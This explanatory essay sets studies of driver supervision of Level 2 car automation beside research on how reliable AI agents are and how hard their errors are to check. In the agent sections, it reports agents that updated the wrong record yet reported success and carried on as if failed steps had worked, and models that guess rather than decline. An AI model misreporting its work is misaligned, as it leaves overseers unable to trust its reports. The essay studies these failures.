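Automation that distracts drivers could still make driving safer if it prevented enough crashes. In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with and without features such as automatic emergency braking.

IIHS (2024) reports that 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, the reduction was 13 percent for those with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25 percent for those that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction. The extra benefit of cruise control is uncertain, because BMWs with it also had a more capable version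 of emergency braking.

Insurance claims include many low-speed scrapes and don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so a benefit on motorways could be missed. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 US states. She counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, the types that Level 2 systems are most likely to prevent.

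Emergency braking again did well. Rogues with it had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than Rogues without it. At first sight ProPILOT did well too. These are the crash rates of Rogues with ProPILOT, compared with Rogues that had only the matching crash-avoidance features:

| Type of crash | On motorways | On roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
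| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The motorway results are borderline statistically significant, and the results for slower roads make them harder to attribute to ProPILOT. Drivers seldom use such systems on slow roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the ProPILOT cars crashed less even on these roads, something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible.

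Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in lane departures on motorways was greatest in the dark, at 43 percent. But in other IIHS research, better headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 percent. People who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

Low use is another reason to doubt that ProPILOT produced the 26 percent reduction. Cicchino cites a study in which Volvo drivers had their Level 2 system on for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT for 20 percent of theirs, and those miles would otherwise have been as risky as the rest, it could have prevented at most 20 percent of their motorway crashes, even if no crashes happened while it was on.

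Low use also makes a real benefit hard to detect. With the same 20 percent use, a system that halved crash risk while it was on would lower the overall crash rate by only 10 percent. Cicchino had only 69 motorway lane departures by ProPILOT cars to analyse.

The slow-road comparison has a weakness too, as Cicchino acknowledges, because she knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If ProPILOT owners did 50 percent of their driving on motorways and other owners did 40 percent, the ProPILOT cars would have 25 percent more motorway crashes per mile of total driving and 17 percent fewer crashes elsewhere, even if both groups were equally safe on each type of road. Correcting for this would change the reduction in rear-end crashes to 41 percent on motorways and 32 percent on slow roads. The reduction would then be larger on motorways, as expected if ProPILOT works. So the slow-road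 results remove the best reason for crediting ProPILOT, but they don't prove that it has no benefit.

Cicchino found no significant benefit for BMW's system. BMWs with the system had 11 percent fewer motorway lane departures than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more.

All these cars are at least seven years old, and newer systems may be better. Cicchino cites a 2022 study of General Motors' Super Cruise, by Leslie and colleagues, that also found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. In March 2026 the NTSB still relied on Cicchino's results when it questioned whether Level 2 systems improve safety. Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021 only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate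 highways, and emergency braking can already prevent many of those.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's March 2026 report on Ford's BlueCruise reconstructs in detail how supervision broke down in two crashes, something crash rates don't show. In both, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
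| Road | Straight, lit motorway | Curve in a motorway work zone |
| Ford's speed | 75 mph | 72 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Time the stationary car was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic blocked the view |
| State of the Ford driver | No sign of intoxication | Impaired by alcohol |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In both crashes, neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away. Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, speeds at which Ford's cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles. Emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 feet away. The detection had a confidence score of 0, and emergency braking required a score of 5. The software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even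 if the warning sounded.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station and spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the navigation screen. A driver ahead had steered around the stationary Honda, so it was possible to see it in time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the middle lane as contributing factors. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times Texas's legal limit. That may be why he had stopped there, but investigators could not establish the reason.

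In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit them while the Prius driver was standing in the road and the other man was getting out of his car. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis and was probably looking at a phone. The NTSB attributed the crash to alcohol impairment, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and to distraction caused by her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it.

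Speed contributed to the Philadelphia crash. At 45 mph, the stationary car would have been in view for almost eight seconds, and the Ford's emergency systems would have been more likely to help. The NTSB also blamed Ford for letting BlueCruise run so far above the limit. Ford offered a cruise control that adapts to speed limits, but drivers could set it to as much as 20 mph over the limit. The car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, so unless the camera had read the temporary signs, it would have allowed 75 mph.

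In both crashes the automation failed and the driver didn't catch it, but the San Antonio crash is the better example of what can go wrong with supervised automation. The driver was apparently sober, knew the system and had plenty of time to react. The driver in the other crash was drunk and doing 72 mph in a work zone, and might well have hit the same cars with BlueCruise off. Even in San Antonio, the NTSB had to infer overreliance from the driver's behaviour, and he might have looked at the map for just as long while driving by hand.

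Better emergency braking could make such crashes less deadly without making drivers more attentive. A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and to start braking for them at up to 90 mph. In the NTSB's example, a car at 74 mph that begins to brake 146 feet away hits the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed lowers the chance of serious or fatal injury from 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

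### What the Tesla figures can show

Since July 2021, carmakers have had to report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. The carmaker with the next highest count had reported 99, and Ford had reported 35.

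Much of this gap may come from how carmakers learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, and that data was the source for 83 percent of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

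If Tesla had reported only the crashes it learned of in other ways, it would still have reported about 415, four times as many as any other carmaker. But Tesla drivers may also drive many more miles with Level 2 automation on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report that mileage, and NHTSA has not done so. Without it, nobody can turn the crash counts into crash rates.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable Level 2 system. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two inquiries:

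- One, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars. It followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations, and a series of crashes.
- The other covers 3.2 million cars and concerns poor visibility, in which FSD may fail to detect a problem or warn the driver. NHTSA escalated it in March 2026.

The visibility inquiry is about a possible silent failure. It could find a dangerous defect in FSD even if the resulting crashes are rare, but it can't show whether people crash more often with FSD than without it.

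Individual crashes are harder to interpret. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) identified the crashes from federal filings, but the public versions are redacted. A system can also be on during a crash without having caused it. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (July 2026) reported another case, in which the driver had overridden FSD.

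Claims Journal also reports that a member of Congress wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos that seem to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Such videos are good evidence that some drivers stop supervising altogether. They reveal little about the effect on crashes because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, someone who falls asleep with automation on might also have fallen asleep while driving by hand and run off the road.

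Tesla's *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use and one for every 993,000 miles without it. The crash rate was 6.4 times as high without Autopilot, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10 percent of the crashes, so the crash rate per mile was about 3.2 times as high on other roads. If drivers used Autopilot only on interstates and drove by hand everywhere else, adjusting for this difference would reduce Tesla's ratio from 6.4 to about 2. The real split is less extreme, so the correction should be smaller. But drivers also tend to switch automation off in difficult conditions, which makes the miles driven with it on safer still. Cicchino cites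 a study by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving and found the two crash rates closer together than Tesla had reported.

Tesla also compares its cars with the US average of one crash for every 702,000 miles. This comparison is weaker because the average includes old cars without emergency braking. The average is also based on crashes that the police recorded, while Tesla counts those severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint.

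### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars have no driver who could fail to supervise them. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

Waymo's figures avoid some of the problems with Tesla's. Waymo knows where its cars travelled, and no driver can take over the difficult miles and leave the software with the easy ones. The result still depends on how well the company chose its human comparison. It is also weak evidence about deaths, because Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would lead to only about three.

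A low injury rate doesn't make the cars dependable. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

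Dependable automation would not have driven into the closure. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would not count against Waymo in a comparison of injury crashes, even one that included November. The incident also shows how one weakness can affect many cars running the same software. California and Waymo responded by narrowing the conditions in which the cars operate.

It is tempting to set Waymo's 82 percent beside the small or doubtful benefits of Level 2 and conclude that removing the supervisor makes cars safer. But the studies compare different things:

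| Study | What it compares | Roads | Crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | Rogues with and without ProPILOT | Motorways and slow roads, separately | Police-reported rear-end crashes and lane departures |
| Tesla | Teslas with Autopilot on and off | All roads, in different proportions | Crashes that set off an airbag or other restraint |
| Waymo | Driverless cars and human drivers | Where Waymo operates | Crashes with injuries |

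Waymo compared its cars with people driving by hand, not with people supervising automation. Its cars also have detailed maps of the places they serve and more sensors than a 2018 Nissan Rogue. The company maintains the cars and can withdraw them from a road overnight. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap in results. To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without a person responsible for watching it.

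## AI assistants and agents that usually succeed

Waymo can list the places where its cars drive themselves, but nobody can list every task an AI assistant will be given, because it accepts almost any request someone can put into words. An agent also carries out the request, for example by changing a hotel booking or rewriting part of a program. Most assistants and agents run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text.

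Mistakes by AI assistants and agents are often hard to see. A driver watching the road can see the car leave its lane, but a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, then checked the records the agents had changed. Many failed attempts ended with no sign of trouble. In some, the agent had updated the wrong record and reported success.

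The same request can also succeed one day and fail the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible, and agents that could do a task often did not succeed in all five runs. Most of the models coped well when a tool failed or returned an error, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased. In their example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan".

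How difficult a task seems to a person is a poor guide to whether these systems will fail at it. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69 percent of the retail tasks but only 8 percent of the car insurance tasks, although both involve looking up records and applying a company's policy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers gave its agents jobs, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Mythos 5 could do software tasks that no public model METR had tested could do, but that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

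### Errors that compound

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If one error ruins the task and errors at each step are independent, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

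An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right will fail nearly two in three 20-step tasks, if its errors are independent and any one of them is enough to fail the task.

The table underestimates completion rates if the agent notices and fixes some of its own mistakes. An agent that fixed half of its errors would in effect get 97.5 percent of steps right instead of 95, and would complete 60 percent of the 20-step tasks instead of 36. But current agents are weak at recovering from errors. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main symptom, and across 14 models an average of 80 percent were cases where the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked.

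### Measuring repeated success

Suppose two agents each score 90 percent on a test of 100 tasks. The first has a 90 percent chance of doing any task correctly, so its chance of doing the same task correctly eight times in a row is 43 percent. The second always succeeds at the same 90 tasks and always fails at the other ten. A manager could give the second agent those 90 tasks and keep the other ten for people, but would need to check all of the first agent's work.

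Researchers run each task several times to tell such agents apart. They report the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed, known as pass^k. Pass@k suits jobs where someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as finding a proof that a computer can check, while pass^k suits jobs where every attempt needs to succeed, such as issuing refunds.

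Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Model | Average success | Tasks done correctly all 20 times | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra is far more predictable. It did 238 of the 507 tasks correctly every time and usually failed at the rest. Kimi-K3 did only 89 correctly every time and succeeded at each of the others roughly half the time. Qwen3.8-27B did 89 percent of the tasks correctly at least once, so its failures are mostly due to inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

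The average success rate alone is also a poor guide to repeated success. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5 percent, yet it got nearly half of the tasks right 20 times in a row, because its successes were concentrated on particular tasks. If it had had a 66.5 percent chance on every task, it would almost never have got one right 20 times in a row.

An agent that succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts at a task could still have a failure rate as high as 14 percent on that task, at 95 percent confidence. The customers in the test were also simulated and cooperative. An agent at work gets new tasks instead of the same one 20 times, so its supervisor would have to guess which new tasks resemble the ones it does dependably.

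The same gap appears in smaller tests. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times. A Claude Opus model completed only 17 at least once, but completed six of them every time. On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were between a half and two-thirds lower when an agent had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

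### Consistency apart from accuracy

Pass^k still rewards accuracy, since an agent that never succeeds scores zero. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency alone. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, they score it (2p − 1)² for that task, then average the scores over all the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

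They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general research tasks. Consistency was low throughout. Over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than their overall reliability score, which covers consistency, robustness and predictability. That score rose only slightly, with a moderate improvement on customer service tasks and hardly any on research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task.

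Part of this disappointing result may come from the measure. A model that improves from a 10 percent chance of success on every task to a 50 percent chance falls from 0.64 to 0 on consistency, though most users would prefer the improved model. If it improves further, to 90 percent, it scores 0.64 again, the same as when it nearly always failed. The customer service test also had only 26 tasks, which the researchers kept from a larger set in which others had found errors. Still, the finding that accuracy and consistency can change separately doesn't depend on these details, and Li and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support it.

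### Time horizons at 50 percent and above

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, and the tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, gives a longer figure of about a working week.

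The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, it had measured how long humans took for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

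Someone deciding what to hand over without checking needs a much higher success rate than 50 percent, and the horizon shrinks quickly as that rate goes up. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours for 50 percent success, but at only about one hour for 80 percent. (In March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the first figure as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.)

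Compounding errors alone would not produce such a large drop. If the model had the same small chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or nearly five hours. The measured figure was an hour, so the model must have failed at a fair number of tasks that people finish quickly. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and extending the February curve puts the horizon for 95 percent success at about three minutes. That is a long extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks in the test could distort it, but it shows that a 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to the work a model can do dependably.

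Performance may also be lower on the work that people actually need done. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used the companies' internal data to calculate an 80 percent horizon for real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below what METR's trend would suggest. These are one person's estimates, but OpenAI's own figures also suggest lower performance on real work. Its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, double the share in March.

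Agents do worst where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. However, the best was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

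### Guessing

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

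The name is easy to misread, because a model with a 59 percent rate can be wrong in far fewer than 59 percent of its answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The model with a 59 percent rate gives about 24 wrong answers and admits ignorance on the other 16 questions, so 28 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. The model with a 4 percent rate gives one or two wrong answers, which is under 3 percent of the answers it gives. The models differ in the same way as the clerk's two invoice programs, one of which left blank the fields it could not read.

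### Developers who work with AI

Programmers were among the first to use these systems heavily. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent.

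The slowdown was partly due to the time spent checking the AI's work. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain than a newcomer. The models date from early 2025, when time horizons were around an hour, so the slowdown is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect now. Developers may continue to overestimate how much time AI saves them, because people notice the minutes an assistant saves more easily than the time they spend repairing its work.

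METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to work 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, but neither result was statistically significant. METR considers the data unreliable, partly because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the estimate.

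Because so few people are willing to work without AI, METR has tried comparing one model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better model clearly helped, but the task suits AI unusually well because anyone can time the program to see whether a change worked.

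*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is a good result for fallible automation, but people reverse only the mistakes they discover, and twice the output at the same error rate contains twice as many errors.

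According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could arise without any time lost to AI's errors. If writing code made up 36 percent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by only 30 percent.

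### People who receive wrong advice

Errors matter more when people can't test the output by running it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks and let some of the consultants use GPT-4, a model from 2023. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced better work. The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Of the consultants without GPT-4, 84 percent solved it, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it.

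Both results came from the same assistant and the same kind of user, and the consultants had no warning of which kind of task they were facing. Whether a firm gains overall depends on how often its work includes the second kind of task and how much harm a wrong recommendation does.

Flawed AI advice can mislead doctors too, even those trained to use AI critically. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course in this diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice was unaltered. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial didn't test whether flawed advice was worse than none. Advice that is wrong half the time is also far worse than most assistants give, although such frequent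 errors gave the doctors more chances to become suspicious.

A review of 106 such experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Peh and colleagues, found that people with AI outperform people alone on average, but often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. A likely reason is that the person decides when to overrule the AI, even when the AI is better at the task. People can therefore do better on average with AI than without it while still accepting many of its wrong answers and rejecting many of its right ones.

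People can also supervise an agent at a few chosen points instead of checking everything. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social science studies. When the agents worked alone, 72 percent of 100 studies had a critical failure, such as invented references or conclusions that did not match the results. The failure rate was 16 percent in another 100 studies, where a person approved the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed programs did the calculations.

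The design added human approvals and fixed programs together, so it can't separate their effects, though a smaller experiment suggested that each helped. The 16 percent failure rate must also leave out many supervised studies that were merely unconvincing, since reviewers found the method credible in only 65 percent of them.

### Will better models make checking unnecessary?

Agents should eventually become reliable enough, at least for particular tasks, that people can stop checking their work. Under the cost formula for imperfect aids, checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare and minor enough, and agents are improving fast. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, so enough progress in accuracy would end the problem.

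That point may be further off than the trend suggests. To complete 99 percent of 20-step tasks, an agent that can't recover from errors can make only about one error in 2,000 steps. People also give better agents harder work. If someone always assigns tasks as long as the agent's time horizon, the agent will fail half of them, whether the horizon is one hour or 100. A better agent then allows more ambitious projects, but its work needs as much checking as before. Rabanser and colleagues add that how reliable an agent must be depends on its role, since an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

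The opposite worry is that rarer errors are harder to catch. One reason is that reviewers become complacent. Another is that better models may stop making obvious mistakes before subtle ones, so even a careful reviewer would miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a model makes one error in each of ten reports out of 100, and eight of the errors are obvious and two subtle. A reviewer who catches every obvious error and a quarter of the subtle ones lets through 1.5 on average. If a new model makes only the two subtle errors, its reliability rises from 90 to 98 percent, but an equally careful reviewer still lets through 1.5, so readers receive just as many wrong reports.

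The new model is still an improvement, since somebody no longer has to correct the obvious errors. The example also rests on the assumption that the new model makes as many subtle errors as the old one, which nobody seems to have tested. Whether it does probably depends on the work. Automatic tests catch many subtle errors in code, and developers can use them to train the model and check its output. No similar tests exist for a legal opinion or a research plan, so newer models may mainly get better at sounding right on such work.

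### AI as the checker

If people can't keep up with the checking, another AI could do it, but this helps only if the second AI doesn't miss the same errors that the first one makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this overlap. Suppose one model writes 1,000 pieces of code with flaws in 50 of them, and a second model misses 20 percent of flaws that researchers have planted. If the two fail independently, about ten of the 50 flaws will get through. If 40 get through, Ghanem's ratio of coincident failures is 40 divided by ten, or four. Models that share training data may well have a high ratio, because the shared data can lead both to treat the same flaws as normal code.

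Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for systems in which AI writes, defends and attacks the same software. But he cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If so, AI models could get worse at catching each other's errors even as they improve at other tasks.

AI checkers also put too much trust in their tools. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) reported an experiment in which language models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, with the help of notes from a program that analyses code. The researchers used 916 pairs of flawed code and its corrected version. They falsified some of the notes, either listing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or listing a present one as missing (a false alarm). The models could have disproved either kind of false note by reading the code.

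False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. This may be because an alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look for the check and find it, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. The pattern held on average in a confirmatory test of seven more models.

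Dixon and colleagues found the reverse in people, for whom false alarms did more harm than misses. But the participants dealt with alarms repeatedly while doing another task and learned to discount them. The models had no other task and assessed each piece of code separately, so a false alarm couldn't lead them to discount later alarms.

Telling the models to be sceptical of the notes did not reliably help, and the instruction that worked best on one set of code failed on another. Liu and Gao had more success when a model first compared each note with the code in a separate step and then saw which notes were false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

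## Ways to make failures predictable or easier to catch

Telling people to be careful doesn't reliably work. Ford tells BlueCruise drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but the NTSB considers such instructions of limited use and would rather cars were designed to keep drivers involved. Some remedies make it easier to tell where a system will fail, while others give the supervisor a reason to keep paying attention or check whether they are.

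### Limiting where the system works

A carmaker can make failures more predictable by preventing its system from running where it performs badly. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise works only in Blue Zones, which are motorways with detailed maps, lanes of suitable width and no sharp bends. The car enforces this limit, so the driver doesn't have to remember which roads qualify. The NTSB had asked six other carmakers for such restrictions after an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, and it considers Ford's beneficial.

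However, both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened inside the permitted domain. Ford drew the boundary around roads where the car can follow its lane, but the cars failed to respond to stationary vehicles at more than 65 mph. A 65 mph limit on hands-free driving would have matched that failure better, and would add less than seven minutes to a 100-mile trip otherwise driven at 70 mph. The car might still have hit something, because its sensors would still have had to recognise the obstacle, but the driver would have had more time to see it. The NTSB wants speed limits that reflect what the whole system can handle, and calls the 113 mph maximum in hands-required mode clearly excessive.

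The car also changes mode whenever it crosses the boundary of the system's domain. In about ten minutes of driving covered by Ford's records shortly before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted the driver, who took hold of the wheel within two seconds both times. But every change can leave the driver unsure which mode the car is in, and a narrow domain makes the system less useful, as buyers of Level 3 cars discovered.

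### Stating confidence and leaving cases blank

A program can also report how sure it is of each answer and leave the doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the expenses program would make 50 errors in 1,000 claims. It gives 99 percent confidence to 800 claims and gets eight of them wrong, 90 percent to another 150 and gets 15 wrong, and 46 percent to the last 50 and gets 27 wrong. A claim still takes ten minutes by hand and a wrong payment wastes 200. Nobody checks the claims the program handles:

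| Claims the program handles | Claims left to the clerk | Wrong payments | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Confidence of 90% or more | 50 | 23 | 5,100 |
| Confidence of 99% | 200 | 8 | 3,600 |
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The program should leave a claim blank if it has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong, because the expected loss is then more than ten minutes. With this cutoff, the work takes less than half as long as it would if someone checked every claim and caught 70 percent of the failures.

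This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. If the program gave 99 percent to the middle group too, the office would accept those claims and send out 23 wrong payments instead of eight. Too little confidence can cost even more, because a program that gave 90 percent to its best group and less to the others would leave every claim to the clerk.

An audit could let the office correct for the first program's underconfidence, because the office could lower the cutoff to 90 percent once it knew how good those claims were. No cutoff would work for the overconfident program, because it gives the same number to its good and middling work, and the office would have to accept both or reject both.

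An automated system's confidence can be misplaced. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, Ford's driver-monitoring software rated the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence, according to the NTSB, although he spent four of those seconds looking at the navigation screen. The software had recorded his glances correctly but used a poor definition of attention.

When automation leaves a case blank, someone also has to handle it. A clerk can fill in a missing figure the next day, but a car at 75 mph can't wait, so a Level 3 car has to request a takeover and keep driving competently for several seconds afterward. An AI assistant can decline to answer, and some models do this far more often than others when they lack the answer. But a low rate of guessing doesn't show how many good answers the model also withheld.

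### Sharing the steering

Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used Level 2 systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped centring the car when the driver steered.

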